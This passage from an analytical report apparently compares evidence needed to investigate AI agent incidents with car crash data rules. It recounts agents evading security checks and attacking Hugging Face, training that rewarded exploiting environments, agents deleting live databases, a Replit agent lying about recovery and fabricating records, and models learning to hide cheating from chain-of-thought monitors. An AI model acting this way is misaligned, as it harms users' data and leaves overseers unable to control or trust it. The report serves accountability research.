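The limit on raw reasoning is the hardest of these to justify as protection for a trade secret. Most of the published passages are a sentence or two long, and another seventy of that length would be useless for distillation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, also includes raw passages. One of them appears to be the original of a passage that METR could only paraphrase.

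Comparing the two versions shows what a paraphrase can lose. In the raw version, an agent considering whether to look into some bugs that don't affect its own task writes, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." In METR's version, the work might free other agents' time and "they could find a generally useful approach". The meaning is close, but the paraphrase drops the word "collective", and whether the agents thought of themselves as a group was one of the main things the investigators wanted to know. The raw text is also so compressed that anyone paraphrasing it has to choose one reading. METR marks the places where it was unsure, and it left out one passage because it couldn't tell whether an agent expected a method of faking its results to work. Readers can't see the original wording of that passage either, because it was not among the thirty.

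### How much is METR's assurance worth?

At the top of its report, METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions". The researchers had read the originals, so they could judge this, and they could have refused to make the statement. The agreement let OpenAI remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and METR used the statement to tell readers whether it had lost a dispute about something important.

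This assurance covers only redactions that the report doesn't mention, so it doesn't extend to the missing context on training, which the report does mention. It also covers only METR's conclusions, which answer the seven questions. A fact could be irrelevant to all seven and still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether OpenAI had been careless.

A sceptic could also object that OpenAI influenced the text by commenting on successive drafts. In response, METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as correcting errors. METR admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies. It knew during the work that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and it writes that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It still stands by its substantive claims, and says that OpenAI was very forthcoming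 with answers and data. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

Another weakness is that the researchers had most of the transcripts for only two days. They searched the full set for large joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks, but didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis. METR responds that OpenAI twice extended a visit originally planned for two days, and that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI help.

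The visits also show a drawback of reading records only on the owner's premises, as Giancarlo had suggested for trading firms' source code. METR wrote much of its report elsewhere, without the transcripts, and explains in several footnotes that it could not confirm a detail because the team had already left. For example, it can't say for certain whether one agent went through with its decision to sacrifice its own task in an experiment for the group. Secure remote access to the records, or one more day on site to check the draft, would have fixed this without making anything more public.

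Despite these weaknesses, METR's limited statement seems credible. The published answers are detailed and unflattering to OpenAI, and apart from the training context, the redactions that METR describes don't seem to hide anything that could reverse those answers. The public version still explains what the agents did, how they worked together and what they were trying to achieve.

### What stayed out of scope

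The day before the agreement, METR published a description of what an independent investigation of this kind could cover. Six of the seven questions closely resemble questions in that description. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. That question is sensible, but it is also the most likely of the seven to spread the blame.

The agreement left out three topics from METR's description: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The review period ended on 13 July, before the agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

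The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose. OpenAI writes in its technical report that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a weakness in the setup, copied the hidden library into its answer and received a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface with no way to do so. It took control of the computer to change the time, and training rewarded that too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

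This is embarrassing for OpenAI to publish, which makes it more believable. But OpenAI chose the examples, and its chart of the increase covers only "some part of training". METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking the report's claims. Nobody outside the company can say how often training rewarded such behaviour, or whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

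Investigators might be able to check the account without the weights, by reading a sample of training transcripts and the reward each one received. The trade secret objection is much stronger here than for the incident's own transcripts, because the sample would reveal which tasks OpenAI trains on and how it scores them. That is a reason not to publish the sample, but OpenAI could show it to investigators on its premises, as it did with the incident's transcripts.

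The public also relies on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew before the attack. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Evidence about these decisions would be in alerts, incident tickets and messages between employees, not in the agents' transcripts. A competitor would learn little about how to build a model from most of these records.

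Legal privilege might cover the later analysis by the security company CrowdStrike and other outside experts OpenAI hired to assist its lawyers, but it probably does not cover these earlier records.

### METR's reviews at Anthropic

METR examined a different kind of evidence in its work at Anthropic earlier in 2026. In March, it reviewed the company's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it a version with five passages missing from the public one. Anthropic also supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

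In May, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on the March material again and tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. These marks usefully add to a general statement about redactions because they show readers which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. On the page presenting the review, METR (2026) promised a further review if the revisions materially affected its opinions.

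These reviews were broader than the seven questions at OpenAI because they assessed a company's whole argument about a type of risk. But an unredacted argument is a poor substitute for transcripts when the goal is to work out what happened in a particular incident. A company writes a risk report to persuade, and the reviewer starts from the evidence it selected. At OpenAI, the researchers could check the selected evidence against the message board.

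METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also gives an assurance about redactions. It states that, beyond what it notes, none of the four companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. That could mean that companies can usually protect their secrets without affecting an investigator's findings, or that METR tends to draw conclusions it knows it can support in public. The statement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Finding out would require a second reviewer with the same access and no say in the first report.

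## Which records are needed to decide who was at fault?

METR's researchers could explain what OpenAI's agents did, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had been careless. Deciding who was at fault requires knowing both, and each depends on different records.

An investigator has to establish what happened, who authorised it and why the agent acted as it did. A user may have told it to, or it may have read hostile text that an attacker planted. A tool may have returned a wrong result, or the scaffold or the model may have failed. The investigator must then decide whether the party responsible for that cause took due care, since an agent can do damage even when every company involved took reasonable precautions.

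### Why "the model did it" is not an answer

Courts in negligence cases usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular act or omission, a test called but-for causation. In the PocketOS case, many acts and omissions meet this test. The database would have survived if the agent had not sent the deletion command, if nobody had left the token in a file the agent could read, if the token had worked only for managing web domains, the job PocketOS created it for, or if Railway's system had required confirmation. Courts can use the test to rule parties out. If Railway's log showed that some other program had sent the command, Cursor and Anthropic would be ruled out. But courts can't use it to choose between parties whose conduct all contributed.

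To decide who was at fault, a court considers who had a duty to prevent the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. Nobody can sue the model itself. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and effective from 1 January 2026, also bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

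California already had a general duty of care. According to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill, this duty makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves.

Suppose California law applied to the PocketOS case. If a car rental firm sued PocketOS over lost bookings, PocketOS could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, because PocketOS used the agent. If PocketOS sued Cursor, Cursor could reply that PocketOS had left a powerful token unsecured. Each company could still shift the blame, but only if it had the records to prove another party's conduct.

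### Matching causes to records

Ezell and colleagues adapted a checklist of possible causes from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. They divide the causes into three groups and match each group to the records that could confirm the causes in it.

| Group | What it includes | Records that bear mainly on it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | System prompt, scaffold logs, system documents and change logs, the software itself |
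| Contextual factors | An unclear task, faulty or over-powerful tools, missing, wrong or hostile information | User's prompts, outside text the agent read, and all tool information, such as versions, access requirements, errors and stored data |
| Cognitive errors | Overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, or carrying out a choice badly | None |

The model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and log details such as times and identifiers are relevant to all three groups. The system's settings and access to the model are also relevant to all three, though investigators would need them mainly to reconstruct the event.

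Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents have human-like minds. In their example, a coding agent has to add card payments to a website. It might overlook an existing payment page, or fail to realise that subscriptions need repeat billing. It might build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out the error handling.

Most incidents have causes in more than one group. If a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the hostile page is a contextual factor and the missing input filter is a system factor. Ezell and colleagues want to find everything worth fixing, so they don't rank the causes. Someone deciding fault also has to ask whether the developer, deployer, user or tool provider controlled each cause.

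Ezell and colleagues wrote mainly about accidents. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts about what to report when someone attacks an agent. Their list includes everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, because an attacker can plant an instruction there that takes effect much later. It also includes the messages between agents and the delegation chain, which runs from the person or agent that started the task to the agent that acted. An agent may work under its own identity or under a user's, with all of that user's permissions. Without the delegation chain, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the user or the agent chose an action.

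Pustozerova and colleagues also separate what an agent could do from what it did. They would record both the tools available to the agent and the ones it used, and both the autonomy its designers allowed and the autonomy it had at the time. The actual autonomy matters because a person who approved the agent's code before it went live shares responsibility for the result in a way that someone who was away at the time does not.

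Their list includes authentication tokens, but a log containing working tokens would be dangerous to keep. Recording an identifier for each token and what it allowed should be enough to settle questions of authority.

They also distinguish the evidence a company logs from the evidence it discloses. An attacker could break into a company's agent just to trigger a report that reveals the company's secrets, and companies that fear this may report too little. A company can keep a full log and release only part of it, so neither problem is a reason to record less.

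### Finding the faulty step in a transcript

Researchers have tested how well people and AI models can use a transcript alone to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Most of these experiments use multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents with different roles work on one task. Identifying the responsible agent is narrower than deciding who is legally at fault, since one company may run all the agents.

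In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer practical questions. Their definition of the responsible step is a kind of but-for test. Take a failed run τ, replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps and let the later ones follow from the correction. Call the new run τ′, and let Z be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The mistake is decisive if

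Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This is a convention to get a single answer, and a court would have no reason to adopt it.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models then matched the final labels at best 53.5% of the time when naming the agent, but only 14.2% when naming the step.

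By late 2026 the scores had improved a lot. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the right step in 45.4% of cases on one part of the same dataset and 33.3% on the other. The method feeds the transcript to an open model and scores each step using numbers the model computes as it reads. The failed agent's developer would not have to hand over any internals, because the numbers come from the open model. ReCast also scored 91.4% on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, but researchers had deliberately inserted the errors that caused the failures in that dataset, and Jin and colleagues had trained ReCast on other examples from it.

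Fault is harder to locate in long runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 naturally occurring failures, averaging 156 steps. Their best method found the exact step in 24.1% of cases and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault for each type of task would have been right in about 40% of cases. Simple guesses can also do surprisingly well at naming the step. In Jin and colleagues' tests, always blaming the first step was correct for 16.1% of the failures in one part of the 2025 dataset. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports scores as gains over a guess based on position.

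The scores are low partly because people themselves disagree about the answer. For LongRCA Bench, two annotators who read the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) agreed 91.2% of the time on one set of tasks but 66.7% on a set of software engineering tasks.

Researchers also define responsibility differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. LongRCA Bench attributes the failure to the step that introduced the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. A court can face the same choice between a company that made a mistake and a company that should have caught it. The answer depends on each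 company's duties under its contracts and the law, so a better transcript would not settle it.

### Which missing fields do the most damage?

Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of the record help. They collected 220 failures with complete records and hid some of the fields. When their AI investigator saw only the agents' outputs, it found the right step in 17% of cases. Adding the inputs and the system's configuration and design raised this to 30%. Letting the investigator also rerun the system from a suspect step raised the figure only to 33%. They also estimate that at least 21% of the 184 failures in the 2025 dataset cannot be reliably attributed from its output-only logs.

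In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) removed one group of fields at a time from the records of artificial failures. In each failure, part of the system selected a reference to the wrong database entry, and the mistake took effect several steps later. With the complete record, five leading models found the origin of the failure in 40% to 100% of cases. When Zhu and Pu hid the selected reference, no model ever found the origin.

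The zero is partly due to the design of the experiment, because hiding this field made failures with different origins look identical. But accuracy also fell to zero, from between 10% and 24%, when Zhu and Pu redacted the contents of 218 of Chen and colleagues' records, which came from failures that nobody had engineered. The field hidden in the main experiment was a recorded choice, not a chain of thought. A company that redacts what its agent chose, and leaves only event names and times, may therefore make the record useless for finding the cause.

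Standard monitoring logs may not be enough to show who was at fault. When Zhu and Pu cut the records down to fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a widely used monitoring standard, the models still detected nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases.

In another test, the visible record fitted two different origins equally well, and the five models had instructions to report if the evidence was insufficient. Two of them still named a single origin every time. Anyone who uses AI to analyse an incident should first check that the record contains enough evidence to distinguish between the possible origins.

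Records of the scaffold, the ordinary software around the agents, matter too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) re-examined the 2025 dataset and found that 26 of the 58 runs of one system had crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. In 25 of these runs, the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labeled the dataset blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. Some of those agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but the labels don't show that the final answer came from the scaffold.

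### Does the chain of thought give the agent's real reasons?

An agent's chain of thought sometimes contains a false assumption or an explicit plan to do something wrong. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that OpenAI models had written about cheating on a task before they did it. But Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, such as a misleading hint, and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. The 2023 study used much older models, so a court can't use it to determine how often a 2026 agent leaves out its real reasons.

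Training can also make the chain of thought less informative. Baker and colleagues found that if developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model this way. The developer could answer without revealing anything else about its methods.

What an agent writes is usually better evidence than what it leaves out. If an agent writes that a database is in live use and then deletes it, the company can hardly claim that the agent had no way to know it was live. But a hostile email may have influenced the agent even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

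An agent's later explanations are weaker evidence. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, calls them "artifacts, not testimony". In one of its case files, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then falsely said that the data could not be restored, and it also fabricated records. The Verge likewise warned readers to be cautious about the PocketOS story because part of it came from the agent's own account.

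The chain of thought is necessary when fault depends on what the agent recognised or was trying to do, and its inputs and actions fit more than one explanation. METR faced this problem when trying to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face. In a dispute between companies, the chain of thought is usually helpful but not necessary, because negligence depends on what the companies knew and did, and the agent's motives matter mainly as evidence of that. It can still save an investigator a lot of time, for instance by showing which of 200 files made the agent change its plan.

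### A minimal record

The experiments and checklists suggest eight fields that a deployer should keep for any agent that can do serious damage.

| Field | What to keep | What an investigator can't determine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When each step happened, on a clock that matches other companies' logs | Whether a warning or approval came before the act |
| Identity and authority | Which agent acted, for whom, and under whose credentials | Who authorised the action |
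| Model and configuration version | Exact model, settings, scaffold version and system prompt version | Whether a recent change caused the failure |
| Full inputs | Everything the model received at each step, and where it came from | Whether a user, hostile text or the model itself was the cause |
| Tool calls and results | Exact commands, replies and errors | What the agent did, and whether a tool misled it |
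| Permissions | What the agent and its credentials could do at that moment | Whether someone had given it too much access |
| Safeguard events | Which checks ran, what they returned, and any crash or automatic fallback | Whether the scaffold failed |
| Human approvals | Who approved what, when, and what the screen showed them | Whether a person knowingly accepted the risk |

The recorded inputs need to be the text the model received at each step, which can differ from the conversation the user saw. Many scaffolds shorten a conversation when it gets too long, which can remove an important instruction. This is the most cited explanation for an incident in February 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw deleted much of a Meta employee's inbox despite an instruction not to act. According to AI Investigations, this explanation is the user's own reconstruction, and nobody else has examined it. A copy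 of the model's input just before the deletion would show whether the instruction was still there.

Inputs are also the only records that can show an agent overlooked something, although Ezell and colleagues don't match prompts or outside text to cognitive errors. In 41 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent had received evidence against the mistake and never mentioned it. The number is approximate because an AI model did this part of the labelling. Anyone who saw only the outputs of such a run would think the agent was uninformed rather than inattentive.

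A record of an approval is poor evidence unless it includes what the person saw on the screen. If the screen said only "run cleanup script", the person who approved it did not knowingly approve deleting a live database. The log should also show when a safeguard was switched off or never ran, since an investigator could otherwise take an empty log to mean that the safeguards found no problems.

None of the eight fields requires weights, training data or activations. The system prompt and the safeguard logs are the most sensitive, but an investigator can learn that a filter ran and let a command through without seeing the filter's code.

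### Three explanations of the PocketOS deletion

Published accounts of the PocketOS incident differ on how the agent got access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* says the developer gave the model access to the live system, while Crane says the agent found the token on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blames Railway's infrastructure as well as the agent.

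This leaves at least three explanations. PocketOS may have given the agent access to the live system, which would put much of the fault on PocketOS. The agent may have gone beyond its task by looking for a credential and using it without checking what that would affect, which would suggest Cursor or Anthropic was at fault. Or Railway's system may have misled users about what the token could do or what the volume contained.

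The full inputs would show whether PocketOS gave the agent access or the agent went looking for it. An investigator would find the step where the token first appears. If it was in the user's request or in the instructions PocketOS wrote for the agent, PocketOS supplied it. If it first appears in a file the agent opened while searching for credentials, the agent probably overreached. The investigator would also check the approvals log, because someone at PocketOS may have approved the command when Cursor prompted them.

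Tool calls and results would help to decide whether the agent overreached or Railway's system gave it wrong information. They would show whether the agent checked with Railway which environment the volume belonged to, and what reply it received. A reply that wrongly labelled the volume as staging would count against Railway. If the agent never checked, or received a correct warning and went ahead, the problem lies on the agent's side.

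To decide whether PocketOS or Railway was at fault, an investigator would need the permissions record, including how the token was created. Railway's log of the token's creation and a copy of the screen or command that PocketOS used that day should show whether PocketOS could have chosen a token with narrower permissions.

If the agent did overreach, the next question is how to divide the fault between Cursor and Anthropic. The safeguard log would show whether Cursor's scaffold had a check for destructive commands and whether that check ran. The inputs would show whether the model had received a clear rule against such commands. If the model broke such a rule, Anthropic's model failed, though Cursor may still have been wrong to rely on a written rule when it could have blocked the command in software.

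None of these comparisons requires the chain of thought. If the agent never asked about the volume, though, the chain of thought would be useful because it might show whether the agent had considered the risk. More than one explanation may be true, and a court that compares fault can then divide the responsibility.

### What the minimal record can't settle

If the record shows that the model received a clear rule against destructive commands and broke it, that would be strong evidence that the model failed, but not that Anthropic was negligent. Any model will sometimes ignore an instruction. A court would want to know how often this model did so, whether Anthropic knew, and what Anthropic did about it.

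A single transcript can't show how often a failure happens. AI Investigations advises investigators who rerun a model to treat their findings as rates, because the same model can behave differently each time. The developer may already have better figures from its own tests, and AB 316 allows both sides to argue from them. A claimant could argue that the PocketOS deletion was foreseeable if Anthropic's tests before release had shown the model using credentials it wasn't given, while Anthropic would have a good defence if the tests had looked for this behaviour and found almost none.

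A claim about a known defect depends on earlier complaints, incident reports and the company's response to them. The same is true for the other companies. Cursor would have to show how it tested its protection against destructive commands, and Railway would have to show whether customers had already complained about its tokens.

Negligent training is harder to investigate. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep records of training data and methods, evaluation results, and measures to reduce risk. For each new version, they also want a log of changes to the training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffold. The log would show whether a developer had changed something relevant just before the failures began.

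Even complete records may not be enough to identify the cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users excessively. OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed, but could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" when combined. A claimant might therefore do better to argue that the company should have caught the problem in testing, because that doesn't require proving which change was responsible.

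Making that argument also exposes fewer secrets. The results of a test for one dangerous behaviour reveal little about how to build a model, unlike training data and reward rules. An investigator should start with test results, complaints and release decisions, and ask for training records only if those leave a specific question unanswered. OpenAI's admission that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment raises such a question.

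## How do car crash recorders keep crash data apart from the maker's secrets?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates carmakers in the US, wanted investigators to be able to read a car's event data recorder, the device that stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. Several carmakers objected that NHTSA's plan would make them disclose proprietary information. The dispute ended in 2006 with a rule, Part 563 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, that gives investigators the data without requiring carmakers to disclose the engineering behind it.

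Part 563 sets standards for crash recorders but does not require carmakers to install them. Carmakers that do usually make the recorder part of the airbag control system. About 64% of new light vehicles had one in 2005, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006). The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety now puts the figure at over 99%.

### A fixed list of readings

While the car is running, the recorder constantly overwrites a temporary memory with new readings. If the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag deploys, the recorder saves the latest readings to memory that survives a loss of power. After an airbag deployment, it must also lock those readings so nothing can overwrite them.

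Every recorder must store the same 15 items, according to the text of Part 563 on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations. They include the car's speed, the position of the accelerator, whether the driver was pressing the brake pedal, whether the driver was wearing a seat belt, when the front airbags deployed, and how sharply the car slowed during the impact. Another 30 items, such as steering angle and anti-lock braking, apply only in some cars, mostly where the recorder already saves them. The rule also requires speed to be recorded as a whole number of kilometres per hour, covering at least 0 to 200, and the brake as either on or off. Audio and video don't count as event data.

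Most of these readings must survive standard front and side crash tests and remain retrievable for at least ten days afterwards. NHTSA decided not to require recorders to survive fire or immersion in water.

Most new cars still need to record only the last five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, 20 times as many readings. A study had found that five seconds was often too short to show what a driver did on the way into a junction, such as running a red light. The change was due to apply to cars built from September 2027, but carmakers petitioned for more time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) requires 25% of each large maker's recorder-equipped cars to comply from 1 September 2028, with the share rising each year to 100% from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies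 that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

The delay happened partly because recorders were voluntary. The carmakers' trade association had warned that some companies might switch their recorders off if they could not redesign them in time, and NHTSA took the warning seriously. A logging rule for AI agents that applied only to companies already keeping logs would have the same weakness.

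### A reading tool instead of a published specification

Investigators can't use stored crash data unless they can decode it, so NHTSA first proposed that carmakers publish enough technical information for other companies to build a reading device. NHTSA asked only for "non-proprietary" specifications, but General Motors replied that this would still force it to disclose proprietary information and might help people tamper with the data. DaimlerChrysler, Ford and Toyota sent nearly identical comments.

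NHTSA then changed the duty so that a carmaker must ensure, "by licensing agreement or other means", that a tool for reading the required data is on sale within 90 days of the first sale of the car. The maker can keep its data format and internal connections secret, and an investigator with the tool and access to the car can still read the required data. NHTSA expected this to resolve the concerns about proprietary information.

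The readings reveal little about the car's control software because they describe the car's movement and the driver's actions. Many different programs could produce the same ten speed readings. The airbag times are probably the most revealing item. Together with the change in speed, they give one example of when the software fires the airbags, and a rival with thousands of examples might be able to estimate the rule it follows. (NHTSA's investigators had recorder files from about 2,700 crashes by 2006.) But a rival could also buy cars and crash them, and trade secret law permits that kind of reverse engineering.

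### Who may read the data

Before 2015, the US had no federal standard on who owned recorder data, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report 114-147*. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives it to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. The National Law Review lists five exceptions that allow other people to retrieve it:

- a court or another judicial or administrative authority has authorised it
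- the owner or lessee consents
- a federal investigation or inspection requires it
- medical staff need it to respond to a crash
- researchers use it for traffic safety without revealing personal information.

The Wyoming law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act refers to consent from "an owner", who need not be the person who owned the car at the time of the crash. So an insurer that later bought the wreck could apparently consent.

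Some states already had similar laws. California's Vehicle Code section 9951 also requires the registered owner's consent or a court order, with an exception for safety research, according to the text on FindLaw. It covers devices that record where a car has travelled, information that is not among the federal items.

Both laws protect drivers' privacy, and neither gives the maker a right to withhold the readings. Cursor's customers, by contrast, may hold an encrypted chain of thought that only Anthropic can open. The federal Act covers only data in an event data recorder as Part 563 defines it, not video or anything else the car sends to its maker.

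The European Union has required recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144. The regulation prohibits recorders from storing anything that identifies the individual car or its owner, and it lets national authorities get the data for accident research. Anonymous data suits research better than lawsuits, where the parties need to know which car the data came from.

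### When software is driving

Part 563 has no item for whether software was driving. Its brake item records whether someone pressed the pedal, so it may read "off" even when software applied the brakes.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, requires a separate log in cars that can keep their lane without the driver watching the road. The log must record when the system switched on or off, when and why it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Each entry includes the time and the software version. The log has room for about 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use. It shows whether the driver or the software was driving at a given moment, but not why the software steered as it did.

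The US has no equivalent rule. An engineering standards group asked NHTSA to adopt such a log in the 2026 amendment, but NHTSA replied that this was outside the scope of the proposal. NHTSA was also taking part in UN talks on a global regulation for automated driving systems, which might include one. If the US votes for that regulation, NHTSA will have to start a process to consider it.

For now, explaining a crash in which software was driving often requires other records. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019. The report includes a timed account of how the software classified Herzberg, and the main entries were these:

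| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

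Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

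The NTSB explained all of this without publishing any source code. Its account does reveal some of Uber's design choices, such as the one-second delay, and a competitor might have found those mildly interesting. But the code or the trained models would have been much more useful for building a driving system.

Even so, the timeline did not show who was at fault. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Those findings came from video of the operator, phone records and evidence about how Uber ran its tests, none of which reveals how the software works.

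### Benavides v. Tesla

A carmaker may also hold the only complete copy of the useful data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

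The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent crash data to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have this data. After a hacker working for the plaintiffs examined the car's computer and found evidence that Tesla had received the upload, Tesla located the file on its servers. The company denied hiding it on purpose.

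Each side relied on a different kind of record. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden Autopilot's control of the speed by pressing the accelerator, and accelerator position is one of the 15 items in Part 563. The plaintiffs wanted to show what the car had detected before the crash, which event data recorders don't have to store. If the car had kept its own copy of that data and a tool to read it had been on sale, the plaintiffs would not have had to depend on Tesla's search of its servers.

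In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed briefs supporting the company. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

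### Confidential crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. Companies must report the most serious ones, such as those involving a death or an airbag deployment, within five days.

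NHTSA decided in advance that a company may claim confidentiality for only three answers: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA publishes the rest, because that kind of information is already widely available from the police and NHTSA's own crash databases. To withhold part of a narrative, a company must bracket the words, justify the claim in writing and supply both a full and a redacted version, and NHTSA can still reject the claim.

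The 2025 revision gave companies more time to report but kept the three exceptions. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting the reports. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the request but objects to the exceptions, and argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

Recent Tesla reports show how much a redacted narrative can leave out. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted why they had stopped. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data on a New Jersey crash, in which a Tesla crossed a median and killed a man, also contains redactions.

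NHTSA counts a system as "engaged" even if the driver tried to switch it on in the last 30 seconds before the crash and the system did not turn on. So a public entry marked "engaged" doesn't prove that software was steering at the moment of impact. The narrative is the natural place to explain this, but the company can redact it.

A crash narrative can be useful without revealing secrets. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a report to NHTSA about a crash in Dallas in September 2026. The car was driving straight ahead near a work zone when it went over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, one of whom later reported seeking medical care. A rival could probably learn little, if anything, about Tesla's software from this. Tesla could probably explain just as plainly why a car stopped on a motorway, and put brackets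 around any technical detail.

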